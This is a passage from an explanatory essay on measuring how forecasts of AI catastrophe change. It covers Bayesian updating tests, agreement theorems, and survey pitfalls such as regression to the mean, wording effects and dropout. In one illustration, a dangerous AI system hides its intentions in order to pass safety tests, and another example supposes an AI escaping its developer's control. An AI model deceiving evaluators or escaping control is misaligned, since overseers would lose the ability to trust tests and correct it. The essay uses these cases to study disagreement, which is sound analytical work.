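Extinction creates a further problem because no one would be left to record a forecast after it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to human extinction before 2050 and another 5% to extinction between 2050 and 2100. If humanity reaches 2050 and the forecaster learns nothing else, the forecast for extinction by 2100 drops from 10% to 5.3%. Movement is 0.002 and the fall in uncertainty is 0.040. The two are equal on average only if we include the 5% of cases in which humanity dies out before 2050, so the surviving records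 of rational forecasters should show too little movement relative to the fall in uncertainty.

### Regressing the change on the earlier forecast

A second test asks whether a person's starting forecast predicts the revision. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fit the line

change = β₀ + β₁ × earlier probability + error.

For a rational forecaster, β₁ should be zero. A positive value means that high forecasts tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative value means that high forecasts tend to fall relative to low ones, as would happen if extreme forecasters became less extreme.

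He and colleagues used the score on six language models from 2024 and 2025, comparing the beliefs the models expressed at successive steps of their reasoning. With step-by-step reasoning, β₁ was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups, including all 18 that used forecasting questions, which means the models mostly grew more confident in their initial views. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, no coefficient differed significantly from zero. On forecasting questions, set-ups with coefficients further from zero also tended to have worse Brier scores, so the score was related to accuracy.

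These results can't be applied to human beliefs about catastrophe, but the regression can. With only one event, it has the same weakness as the first test. Suppose everyone agrees that some good news halves the odds of catastrophe. A forecaster at 1% drops by 0.5 percentage points and one at 20% drops by 8.9, so β₁ is negative and the group appears to become less extreme. If bad news doubles the odds instead, the two rise by 1.0 and 13.3 points, so β₁ is positive and the same group appears to become more extreme.

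Random error also pushes β₁ downward. Someone who believes 10% but happens to say 15% will probably give a lower number next time, and someone who happens to say 5% will probably give a higher one. A survey of hasty answers would therefore show extreme forecasts becoming less extreme even if nobody had changed their mind.

### Weak and strong evidence

Whether people overreact to evidence depends on how strong it is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) showed 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about an event with a starting probability of 50%. People read too much into signals that were right less than 60% of the time and too little into signals that were right more than two-thirds of the time, with an estimated switching point of 64%. They treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they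 were. By the fitted formula, a signal that should move someone from 50% to 90% moves them only to about 83%.

A signal that is right 64% of the time multiplies the odds by about 1.8. Most news about AI probably changes the odds of a catastrophe by 2100 by less than that. If the finding also applies to AI forecasts, forecasters will tend to overreact to each new model or alarming test result, and underreact to the rare development that should change their minds completely.

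Financial markets showed a similar pattern. Augenblick and colleagues found that option prices on the S&P 500 share index moved too much when expiry was months away and a day's news was little guide to the final value. In the last two weeks, when news was more informative, the excess disappeared or reversed. Forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100 are much further from resolution than those options were.

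How much people update also depends on how confident they are in their starting estimate. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (Chan, Charness et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which subjects looked at a grid of black and white squares for either a quarter of a second or up to 30 seconds. The computer then picked one square, and a test of known accuracy indicated its colour. Subjects who had a longer look were more confident about the grid and gave the test too little weight. A Bayesian's update would depend only on their average estimate of the share of white squares, not on their confidence in it. Specialists who have thought about AI risk for years may underreact to evidence for the same reason.

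### Foreseeable alarm

Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, argues that people who can predict that the next AI systems will frighten them should already be frightened. He had noticed that each new frontier model made unworried people worried. Becoming worried was reasonable for people surprised by the progress, but less so for anyone who had expected it and still became much more alarmed when it came.

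Carlsmith's main example concerns GPT-6, which was hypothetical at the time. Someone is 80% sure that it will be "scary smart". After seeing the model, they would put doom at 50% if it was scary smart and 10% if it wasn't, so they should say 42% today. But in a calm moment they don't feel the fear, so they guess 20% for the scary case and 18% overall. Then the scary model arrives and they jump to 50%. Beforehand, this person would have agreed to sell a ticket that pays $100 if doom occurs for $30, with the sale going through only if the model turned out scary. Once it did, they would value the same ticket at $50.

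Carlsmith made this mistake in 2021. He put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that AI systems capable of causing one would exist by then at 65%, which implied a risk of about 8% if such systems were built. When he imagined facing machines that surpassed humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be far more worried than that. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

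The martingale property also limits the chance a forecaster can give to a large rise. The chance that a probability will ever grow x-fold can't be more than 1/x, since otherwise the average future forecast would exceed the present one. Someone at the 2023 sceptics' median of 0.12% can see at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 12%, and at most a 0.6% chance of ever reaching the concerned group's 20%. Similarly, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom can see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

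Large falls have no such limit. Someone at 20% can, without inconsistency, expect about an 80% chance of one day falling to 0.12%. So the concerned group need not be surprised if they eventually come to agree with the sceptics' number, whereas the sceptics would move to the concerned group's number only after seeing something they should have thought almost impossible.

A predictable increase in worry can be rational. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign saying so after one mile. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign, and your risk will then rise to 10%. Similarly, someone who expects advanced AI but thinks it will probably be safe should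 expect to become somewhat more worried as the technology approaches, then less worried if it proves harmless. But a jump from 8% to 50% when no sign appears would be a mistake, because the missing sign is not evidence about the waterfall's size.

The argument depends on trusting your future self. A person with a fear of flying knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will rise sharply once they board the plane, but they shouldn't raise it now for that reason. Carlsmith generally trusts his later reactions to AI because he will have seen more by then, but he calls this a judgement call. A sceptic could reasonably reply that a vivid demonstration of a clever machine, like boarding a plane, may raise his estimate through fear rather than new evidence.

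The essay also warns against using consistency as a reason to move slowly. Forecasters who realize that last year's 0.1% was careless should correct it at once, even though the correction makes their earlier selves look irrational. Many people's first number was never based on a considered view of what they might learn later. Gowers, for example, changed his mind partly because he heard old arguments for the first time. The simple theory doesn't account for such a change, because an ideal Bayesian has already thought through every argument.

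Changes in probability that follow a forecaster's mood are harder to defend. Carlsmith reports days when doom seems almost unavoidable and days when the argument for it seems far-fetched. A commenter on his essay calculates that a Bayesian at 20% has at most a 2/3 chance of rising to 30%, and then at most a 7/8 chance of falling back to 20%, so the chance of ten such round trips in a row is less than half a percent. Forecasters who regularly alternate between two probabilities would do better to report one in between.

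### When rational people should agree

The martingale property applies to one person. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves the best-known result for two people. If they have the same prior (the probabilities they would hold before receiving any private information), and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, even if the two people have seen completely different evidence. The reason, according to the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson (quoted by Econlib), is that a person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

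Common knowledge is a stronger condition than knowing each other's forecasts. Each person must also know that the other knows, know that the other knows that they know, and so on. A version of Aumann's counterexample with cards numbered 1 to 4 shows the difference. A dealer draws a card at random, and Ann and Ben forecast whether it is a 1 or a 4. Ann is told only whether the card is from the pair 1 and 2 or the pair 3 and 4, and Ben is told only whether it is a 4. Suppose the card is a 1. Ann then puts the chance at 1/2, and Ben puts it at 1/3. Ann can work out Ben's forecast because he would say 1/3 for either a 1 or a 2, and Ben can work out Ann's because she would say 1/2 for either pair. They can still disagree because their forecasts aren't common knowledge. As far as Ben knows, the card could be a 3, and then Ann couldn't work out his forecast because she couldn't rule out a 4.

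Ann and Ben can resolve the disagreement by taking turns to state their probabilities. Ben says "1/3", which tells Ann nothing new, so she says "1/2" again. If the card were a 3, Ben's answer would have ruled out the 4 for her, and she would now say zero. Because she doesn't, Ben realises that the card is a 1 or a 2 and moves to 1/2 as well.

In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved that two people who take turns stating their probabilities for an event, updating each time on what the other said, will eventually agree if they share a prior and each could have received only finitely many different pieces of information. For any number of rounds, there is a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting probabilities until the last round and then agree. Such cases are rare, but they show that people can be learning from a debate even when their stated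 probabilities don't move.

The AI-risk dispute meets few of these conditions. People often mean different events by "doom", and few keep exchanging probabilities until they no longer want to revise them. Aumann also notes that stating probabilities makes them common knowledge only if people trust each other's statements. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a high p(doom) can signal commitment to a cause, that trust is missing.

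The common prior is the most doubtful condition. Aumann attributes the case for it to John Harsanyi, who argued that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. The sceptics and the concerned participants of 2023 knew much the same history but derived different starting probabilities from it. Aumann thought persistent disagreement among people who respect one another might be evidence against Harsanyi's view. Alternatively, he suggested, each side may think the other's reasoning is systematically biased, which sounds much like the AI debate.

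### When shared evidence brings people together

People with different priors might still agree eventually if they see enough of the same evidence. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two people watch the same endless series of observations, and neither rules out anything the other considers possible, their forecasts of future observations will almost certainly become as close as you like. The second condition is stricter than it looks when there are infinitely many possibilities. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* argues that a theory of learning needs real restrictions on people's initial beliefs.

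The theorem sets no limit on how long convergence takes, and the gap between forecasters can widen before it narrows. In 2023 the concerned group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. If both groups received evidence that they agreed was 1,000 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, the concerned group would move to 99.6% and the sceptics to 54.6%, widening the gap from 20 percentage points to 45. A second piece of evidence of the same strength would move both groups above 99.9%, and the gap in percentage points would almost disappear.

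The gap in log-odds stays the same if both groups read the evidence in the same way, because the evidence multiplies both sets of odds by the same number. The odds therefore always differ by a factor of 208. Such evidence can't by itself explain two camps moving closer in log-odds. They may have read the evidence differently, one side may have learned something the other already knew, or someone may have reconsidered their starting point.

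The AI-risk dispute meets the first condition fairly well, since both sides see most of the same systems, accidents and tests. But people who agree about what they will observe may still disagree about the danger unless they also agree on what the observations mean. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) questions the common assumption that enough shared experience removes disagreement. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (2016), by the same economists, shows that the usual results rely on people knowing how likely each signal is under each hypothesis. Even very slight uncertainty about those probabilities can, under some conditions, leave a large disagreement that no further evidence removes.

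For example, two people might each think there is a 20% chance that an AI system is dangerous. Both expect a safe system to pass 90% of its safety tests, and a dangerous one to either pass only 60% or hide its intentions and pass 90%. The first person thinks a dangerous system has a 1% chance of hiding its intentions, and the second thinks it has a 50% chance. After thousands of tests, the pass rate settles at 90%. This divides the first person's odds of danger by 100 and the second person's by 2, so their probabilities fall to 0.25% and 11%.

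The two forecasters started with the same probability, saw the same results and updated correctly, yet their odds now differ by a factor of 50. This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, because both expect the system to pass 90% of future tests. More tests of the same kind won't bring their odds closer together. Bullock similarly concludes that political partisans who update as Bayesians need not agree more as they learn, so their continued disagreement is not clear evidence of bias.

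The second person did become less worried, though, and the martingale property requires this. If a failed test would raise someone's probability of danger, a passed test has to lower it at least a little. Carlsmith recalls overhearing a worried researcher in 2018 who would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort, which is a position no Bayesian can hold. To bring the two people's probabilities together, researchers would need evidence about hiding itself, such as results from an inspection method that both agree would expose it.

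## Building a comparable record and ruling out false signs of moderation

Careless answers, approaching deadlines and changes in who responds can all make forecasters look more moderate even when nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can rule out most of these explanations, but only if they plan for them before collecting the first forecast.

### Setting up the record

Researchers should choose forecasters by a rule unrelated to how their forecasts later change. A list of people known for having changed their minds about AI would show a lot of change. A list of people known for extreme numbers would be nearly as bad, because people picked for an extreme answer tend to give a milder one next time. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) take a better approach in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, recruiting 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations and surveying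 them every month. They also survey superforecasters and members of the public, which helps distinguish a change among experts from a change in everyone's views.

Each question also needs a clearly defined event and time frame. "AI kills more than 10% of the world's population by 31 December 2050" will mean the same thing in ten years, whereas "AI goes badly" may not. It helps to ask both a fixed-date question, with a set deadline such as the end of 2030, and a rolling-horizon question, with a constant window such as the next ten years.

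Forecasters should then answer in the same format every time, preferably by typing a number with any number of decimals. For quantities, such as the share of work hours that AI assists, Murphy and colleagues also collect a range. In their data, forecasters' uncertainty about their own answers accounted for 49% of the total variation and disagreement between forecasters for the other 51%, so recording only best guesses would have missed about half of the variation.

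A good record needs repeat surveys at two intervals. Researchers can use a repeat after about two weeks to measure how much people's answers vary by chance, and later surveys every six or twelve months to detect real change. They should fix the dates in advance. If they send out a survey whenever an alarming new model appears, they will collect answers when people are most worried, and the next answers will probably be lower.

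It also helps to collect people's reasons. Murphy and colleagues' experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and their explanations averaged 92 words. Someone who goes from 20% to 8% may write that safety research has gone better than they expected, or that they now take "catastrophe" to mean extinction only. The numbers are the same in both cases, but only the first explanation describes a change of mind about the risk.

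Finally, researchers should write down, before seeing the data, which result would support which claim. For example, they might decide to say that forecasters have moved toward 50% only if average uncertainty, p(1−p), rises and mean absolute log-odds fall, both by more than they did in the two-week repeat. The measures often disagree, so someone who picks one after seeing the data can usually find support for the conclusion they wanted.

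Forecasters can also commit in advance to how they would update. A crux is a nearer-term question whose answer would change a person's long-range probability by a large amount. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the Forecasting Research Institute planned to have opponents agree beforehand which cruxes would move their probabilities of existential catastrophe. For example, someone at 5% might say they would go to 15% if an AI system escapes its developer's control for a month before 2029, and to 3% if none does. Those numbers imply a 1/6 chance of an escape. If the person actually thinks the chance is 1/2, at least one of the numbers is wrong, and it is better to find out at the start. If an escape happens and the person stays at 5%, they can't easily claim they had expected it all along.

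### Panels, repeated surveys and public statements

In a matched panel, the same people answer the same question at two or more dates. This is the only design of the three that reliably shows which individuals changed. It is also much more precise. If the standard deviation of the forecasts is s and the correlation between the two dates is r, the standard error of the average change is

s√(2(1−r)/n)

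for a panel of n people, against s√(2/n) for two separate samples of n people. With a correlation of 0.8, a panel of 100 is as precise as two samples of 500.

The main burden is people's time. If all 339 of Murphy and colleagues' experts took 44 minutes, each survey would take about 250 hours. People also drop out, and those who stay may stop being typical, because someone who writes about the future of AI every month has probably thought about it more than their colleagues. Researchers can check for this by asking a small new sample the same questions at each date.

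A repeated cross-section puts the same question to different samples from a population. The main example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the questions have been almost identical each time. In 2023 the group wrote to around 20,000 researchers and received 2,778 responses. It pays respondents $50 each. A repeated cross-section doesn't require researchers to stay in touch with the same people for years, but it can't show whether any individual changed their mind. If equal numbers of sceptics and pessimists swapped views, the median and the spread would stay the same.

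Public statements are easy to collect, and some are older than any survey. But speakers choose their own definitions and deadlines, and they choose when to speak. Some people mention a number only when they have just changed it, and journalists tend to ask people who are already famous for extreme ones. Axios points out that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI lab, while people outside hear it as a safety alarm. A speaker who realises this may give the public a lower number than they give colleagues. A researcher using these statements can list the people in advance and search for everything they have said. The record should give the exact words, date and audience of each statement, though it can't show what someone believed in the years when they said nothing.

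### Regression to the mean

Random error tends to make extreme answers milder the next time, an effect called regression to the mean. According to *Regression to the mean* (2005), a paper in an epidemiology journal, the effect grows with measurement error and is more noticeable when researchers follow up only people whose first measurement passed some threshold. A study of well-known sceptics and pessimists would select people in this way.

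Suppose that a group's answers have the same average and standard deviation at both dates, and that z₁ and z₂ are a person's distances from the average in standard deviations. Then, on the usual assumption that the relationship is a straight line,

E[z₂ | z₁] = r × z₁.

If the probabilities that forecasters report a month apart correlate at 0.8, those who were two standard deviations from the mean the first time will average 1.6 the second time, even if nobody has changed their mind.

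This can look like a large change in probabilities. In a group whose log-odds average −2.94 (a probability of 5%) with a standard deviation of 1.5, forecasters two standard deviations below the average say 0.26%, and those two above it say 51%. A month later, the average log-odds of these two sets of forecasters will correspond to 0.48% and 37%. The sceptics will seem to have almost doubled their estimate of the risk, and the pessimists will seem to have lowered theirs considerably.

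A correlation of 0.8 may be too high. In *Measuring Subjective Survival Expectations*, De Bresser (2019) compared two surveys in which the same Dutch people gave their chances of living to particular ages. The median gap between the surveys was one week, and the average was just over three. The correlations were between 0.53 and 0.68, and only about 20% of the answers were identical. At a correlation of 0.6, people who first answered two standard deviations from the mean would average only 1.2 from it the second time. One survey used a scale of 0 to 100 and the other 0 to 10, so answers to identical questions might correlate better. But answers about AI catastrophe might be less consistent, because most people have more practice thinking about their own old age. De Bresser also found that differences between people were more reliable than changes in one person's answers over time, which makes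 changes of mind harder to study.

Regression to the mean can be recognised in two ways. First, the whole group's spread stays the same, because as the extreme people move toward the middle, others move away from it by chance. Second, the effect also runs backwards. If we pick the people with the most extreme answers at the second date, their first answers will be milder on average, as if they had become more extreme.

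Researchers can correct for this with a quick re-test. *Prediction of depression in European general practice attendees* gives 2 to 14 days as the usual interval for questionnaires and used two weeks, which is long enough for people to forget their answers but short enough for their opinions to stay stable. Researchers can then sort people by their first answer and measure later changes from the re-test. In the example above, people who started two standard deviations from the mean would average 1.6 in the re-test and would still average 1.6 a year later if nobody changed their mind. If their average had fallen to 1.2, some of them would have changed their minds. The group as a whole would have moved closer together only if its spread had also fallen.

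The re-test fails if people look up or remember their first answer, because they then repeat the same error. A second re-test at the end of the study is also worth running, because a drop in noise can look like moderation. If the correlation between first and repeated answers is 0.8, a fifth of the variance is noise. If people then became more careful and the noise disappeared, the standard deviation would fall by about 11% even if nobody's beliefs changed.

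### Shrinking deadlines

At the end of 2026, someone gives a 10% chance of AI catastrophe by the end of 2030 and thinks the risk is the same every year. The yearly risk is then

1 − 0.9^(1/4) = 2.6%.

If no catastrophe has happened by the end of 2029, with one year left, this person should give a probability of 2.6%. The table also includes a pessimist who starts at 90% under the same assumption.

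| Date of forecast | Starts at 10% | Starts at 90% | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 10.0% | 90.0% | 80.0 | 4.39 |
| End of 2027 | 7.6% | 82.2% | 74.6 | 4.03 |
| End of 2028 | 5.1% | 68.4% | 63.2 | 3.69 |
| End of 2029 | 2.6% | 43.8% | 41.2 | 3.37 |

Both people still believe exactly what they believed in 2026, but their probabilities seem to converge on both scales. The pessimist ends up close to 50%, and the less worried person appears to have become more extreme.

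This problem is much smaller for distant deadlines. If someone at the end of 2026 gives a 10% chance of an event by the end of 2100, again assuming a constant yearly risk, they should still give about 9.4% after five years without the event.

Few people really think the risk is constant, but we can calculate what should happen for any pattern of risk if we ask for several dates at the start. Let F(t) be the probability that a forecaster gives today for a catastrophe by date t. If they reach t safely and learn nothing else, their probability for a later date T should be

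[F(T) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)].

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives an event a 2% chance of happening by the end of 2028, 10% by the end of 2030 and 16% by the end of 2032. If two years pass without the event or any other reason to change the forecast, their probability for the end of 2030 should fall from 10% to 8.2%. But their answer to the rolling-horizon question "within the next four years" should rise from 10% to 14.3%, because the window now includes 2031 and 2032. A researcher who had asked only the fixed-date question would think the forecaster had become less worried, while one who had asked only the rolling-horizon question would think they had become more worried.

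Some of the questions about AI progress in AI Impacts' survey use rolling horizons, so they refer to different calendar years each time, as Adamczewski notes. "Within 20 years" meant by 2036 in the first survey and by 2043 in the 2023 survey.

Researchers can fix this by including both kinds of question, with a few intermediate dates, in the first survey. They can then calculate what each person should say later if only time has passed, and treat only the difference between that and the person's actual answer as a change of mind.

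### Changed definitions and conditions

Small changes in a question's wording can change forecasts as much as years of news. AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents one of three versions of its question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The broadest covers any such outcome from future AI advances, another adds a limit of 100 years, and the third counts only outcomes that result from human inability to control AI. In 2023 the broad version had a median of 5%, but one of the narrower versions had a median of 10%, even though a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. But if AI Impacts had used one of these versions one year and the other the next, readers might have thought that researchers' fears had doubled or halved.

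Adamczewski's figures show a larger gap. The median probability of full automation within 20 years was 30% when AI Impacts described it as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2% when AI Impacts described the same achievement in terms of occupations.

Extinction and disempowerment are also easy to confuse when comparing forecasts from different years. AI Impacts says it isn't clear how much of the probability in its survey is for literal extinction, and sees some evidence that the share is low. Someone who gives a 20% chance of either extinction or disempowerment might give 5% to extinction alone. If they give the first number in a 2026 survey and the second to a journalist in 2028, they will seem much less worried without having changed their mind.

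Adding a condition to a question has a similar effect. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked AI Impacts' broad question but told respondents to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". They surveyed people attending a talk at Harvard University about a book on AI extinction. The median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Kestin and Soares note that the added condition may explain part of the difference, along with the self-selected audience, the answer format and the two or more years between the surveys. The difference between the two medians therefore shouldn't be treated as a trend over time.

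Public warnings are often conditional too. Axios quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as expecting that humanity will permanently lose control of superintelligence "if we build" it without more robust alignment. To turn that into an overall probability, we would also need Christiano's estimate of the chance that someone builds it that way.

A forecaster's overall probability can fall while their conditional probabilities stay the same. Suppose someone puts the risk at 60% if companies proceed unimpeded and 5% if governments intervene, and considers the two equally likely. Their overall probability is 32.5%. If a new treaty cuts the chance of unimpeded development to 20%, their overall probability drops to 16%. This is a real change in the forecast, but the person considers the technology just as dangerous as before. We need the conditional probabilities as well as the overall one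 to tell this kind of change from a change in how dangerous the person thinks the technology is.

If researchers have to change a definition, they should randomly assign half the forecasters to the old wording and half to the new on the same date. The difference between the two groups' forecasts estimates how much of the apparent trend comes from the wording.

### Changed membership and dropout

If five of ten experts say 2% and the other five say 40%, the average and median are both 21%. If three of those who said 40% leave before the next survey, the average falls to 13% and the median to 2%, even though none of the ten has changed their answer.

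Large studies lose people too. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of the experts dropped out of its 2022 tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. At the Harvard talk, 129 people answered beforehand and 113 afterwards, but only 89 answered both times. Kestin and Soares rightly used those 89 for their main analysis. A further check is to compare the first answers of those who left and those who stayed. If they were similar, dropout is less likely to have distorted the result, though the people who left may still have changed their minds afterwards.

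When few people are missing from a survey, we can test the result by assuming the worst about them. About 95% of the people who started AI Impacts' 2023 survey finished it. AI Impacts supposed that the missing 5% were the least worried people, and that the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the second question on extinction. The true medians would then be the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the recorded answers, which are both still 5%. This method doesn't work for the tournament's experts, because 51% of them are missing and the true median could be almost anything.

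People who never answer are harder to study. In 2023, 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted for its survey didn't take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He objected that some questions required respondents to assume that machines will eventually be able to outperform humans at every task. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer requests for work from strangers. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people and people keen to be heard.

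AI Impacts replies that its invitation doesn't mention risk. It also found that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, so an influx of worried people is unlikely to have produced that number. But this doesn't show how someone like Dietterich would have answered.

A constant bias distorts a trend less than a changing one. If safety researchers are equally overrepresented in every survey, the level will be wrong but the direction may still be right. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, women were only about 66% as likely to respond as invitees in general, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad. If more of them responded next time, the answers would become more moderate even if nobody had changed their mind. AI Impacts also widened its pool in 2023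 from two publication venues to six, so comparisons with 2022 should include separate results for the original two.

### The form of the answer

The largest known effect of question format comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys of the public. When college graduates answered in percent, their median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million.

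The second answer is about 600,000 times smaller. In log-odds the difference is 13.3, compared with 5.3 between the sceptics and the concerned group of 2023. Switching a survey from one format to the other could therefore hide any real change of opinion.

It is unclear which answer is closer to what people believe, or whether most of them had a definite belief. People usually see percentages between 1 and 99, so a percentage box may push their answers up. But the follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples, and its examples of very rare events may have pushed the answers down. A commenter on the institute's announcement wanted to see one version with examples of rare events in percent and another with examples of common events as "1 in X", which would separate the two effects.

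AI Impacts doubts that the respondents behind its 5% median actually had a tiny probability in mind. Someone who believed 0.0001% and felt they had to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had more chance to notice such a mistake, gave similar or somewhat higher answers. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, also expected the effect to be smaller among the tournament's participants, since most experts already had views on the topic and superforecasters are used to probabilities. These arguments are reasonable, but when they were made, nobody had tested the effect on either group.

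*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may misjudge risks written as "1 in X", taking 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. For risks below 1%, it is safer to use the same denominator throughout, such as "out of 1,000,000", and to show the percentage alongside.

Repeating a question may also change answers about very small risks. In its plans for further research, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight once prompted to think about them. A sceptic asked about human extinction from AI every month might therefore drift from 0% to 1% because of the survey itself. Comparison with a group first asked at the later date would show how much of the rise comes from repetition.

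Forecasts also depend on whether researchers ask for a probability or a date. AI Impacts asked half its respondents how likely a milestone was within a given number of years, and the other half how many years it would take for the milestone to reach a given probability. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents asked for a date gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance. Those asked for a probability gave a median of 30% at 20 years, and the median reached 50% only at 40 years.

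Rounding makes some changes look larger than they are and hides others. Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges, the lowest being "under 5%". A sceptic who moved from 0.1% to 4% would appear not to have moved, but someone who moved from 4.9% to 5.1% would appear to move from 2.5% to 12.5%, the midpoints of the two ranges. Floors have a similar effect, because a sceptic already at the floor can only become less extreme. Rounding also discards useful detail. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum reports research in which rounding people's forecasts to broad categories such as "very unlikely" made them significantly less accurate.

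People also round without being told to. In de Bresser's data, 15% of all answers were exactly 50%. Few of the answers in the two surveys were identical, but between 61% and 77% were compatible if each person could have rounded as coarsely as their answer allowed. This test is very generous, since it would count answers of 100% in one survey and 55% in the other as compatible. Someone who rounds to the nearest hundred could mean anything above 50% by 100%. Movements between round numbers in AI forecasts are therefore suspect, because a change from 10% to 5% may be a real halving of the forecaster's estimate or a different way of rounding 7%.

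Survey results about concern, which newspapers often quote beside probabilities, also depend on how the question is asked. In a 2023 poll of US voters, which Kestin and Soares cite, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes another survey in which people listed threats in their own words, and only about 7% of US respondents mentioned AI. People can agree that a danger matters when asked about it, even if they wouldn't have thought of it themselves.

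### Social pressure

People don't always report what they believe. If everyone can see the group's forecasts, those far from the average may move toward it to avoid looking foolish. The spread would then shrink even though their private views are as far apart as before. Others may exaggerate to stand out. *Public Information and Survey of Expectations* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2021) found evidence of strategic incentives even in surveys of professional economic forecasters.

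A worried or sceptical group can have the same effect. The Harvard event had a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, followed by a moderated conversation and audience questions. After the event, the mean probability had risen from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 29 of the 35 people who changed their answer had raised it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report more worry after hearing the case for it, although the survey was anonymous. Another anonymous survey a few weeks later would have helped to show how much of the rise was due to persuasion.

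Group loyalty can keep forecasters from changing their minds. Few people changed theirs in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, and one participant wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn.

Forecasters also hurt their reputations by publicly changing their minds. Suppose someone said in January that there was a 75% chance of a recession, but in February privately believes 50%. If they announce 50% and the recession comes, they get little credit for having been right in January, whereas if they stick to 75% they may still look clever. So they compromise by saying 70%, then 65% a month later. Christiano (2018), in *Epistemic incentives and sluggish updating*, calls this sluggish updating. Forecasters who do this need not be lying, since the same incentives can bias what they sincerely believe.

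Sluggish updating makes real moderation look slower and smaller than it is. It is detectable because each small revision tends to be followed by another in the same direction, which shouldn't happen on average if people report honest and rational beliefs.

But a run of small revisions can be correct rather than sluggish. For example, a forecaster might be waiting for a sign that has a 1% chance of appearing on any day if an event is coming, and never appears otherwise. Every day without the sign multiplies the odds of the event by 0.99, so the odds halve about every 69 days. A forecaster who started at 75% should be at 60% after 69 quiet days and 43% after 138. Each of these revisions is correct, but together they look like those of someone trying to save face. To tell the two apart, we need many questions, including some in which the sign appears and the forecast jumps.

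People disagree about how to fix this. Christiano suggests, among other things, not judging people directly by how their beliefs change and encouraging social disapproval of slow updating, but disapproval could easily backfire. If small revisions look bad and large ones are embarrassing, the safest course is never to revise. A better incentive is to score each person's current forecast every day until the event resolves. Forecasters can't change their past scores, so the best thing they can do each day is report what they believe. This works for questions about next year, but for a catastrophe by 2100, the practical remedies are to collect numbers privately before anyone sees the group's and to compare them with what the same people say in public.

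### From pattern to conclusion

The table assumes that researchers have kept the wording and format constant unless it says otherwise.

| Observed pattern | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| People chosen for extreme answers become milder, but the whole group's spread stays the same | Regression to the mean or people changing places; the group has not converged |
| Forecasts for the end of 2030 fall as the first survey's answers imply | Time has passed; no evidence of a change of mind |
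| The spread shrinks in the full sample but not among people who answered both times | The membership changed |
| Answers jump when the wording, condition or format changes | None, until a random half of the group answers the old version |
| Public numbers converge but private ones do not | People's statements have converged, but not their beliefs |
| In a matched panel, average uncertainty rises and mean absolute log-odds fall, beyond the effects of noise and deadlines | These people moved toward 50% |
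| In a matched panel, the spread falls in points and log-odds, beyond the effects of noise and deadlines | These people moved toward one another |
| Brier scores improve on equally hard questions with known outcomes | Forecasts of those kinds of event became more accurate; forecasts of AI catastrophe may not have |

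## What repeated surveys and panels have found

People might change their forecasts of AI catastrophe because someone argues with them or because new evidence appears over time. Researchers have tested the effect of argument by questioning the same people before and after hearing arguments, over periods from one evening to about four months. Over longer periods, they have mostly surveyed new people each time, except for one panel that answered a question about AI's impact twice, nine months apart.

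### Four months of argument in a tournament

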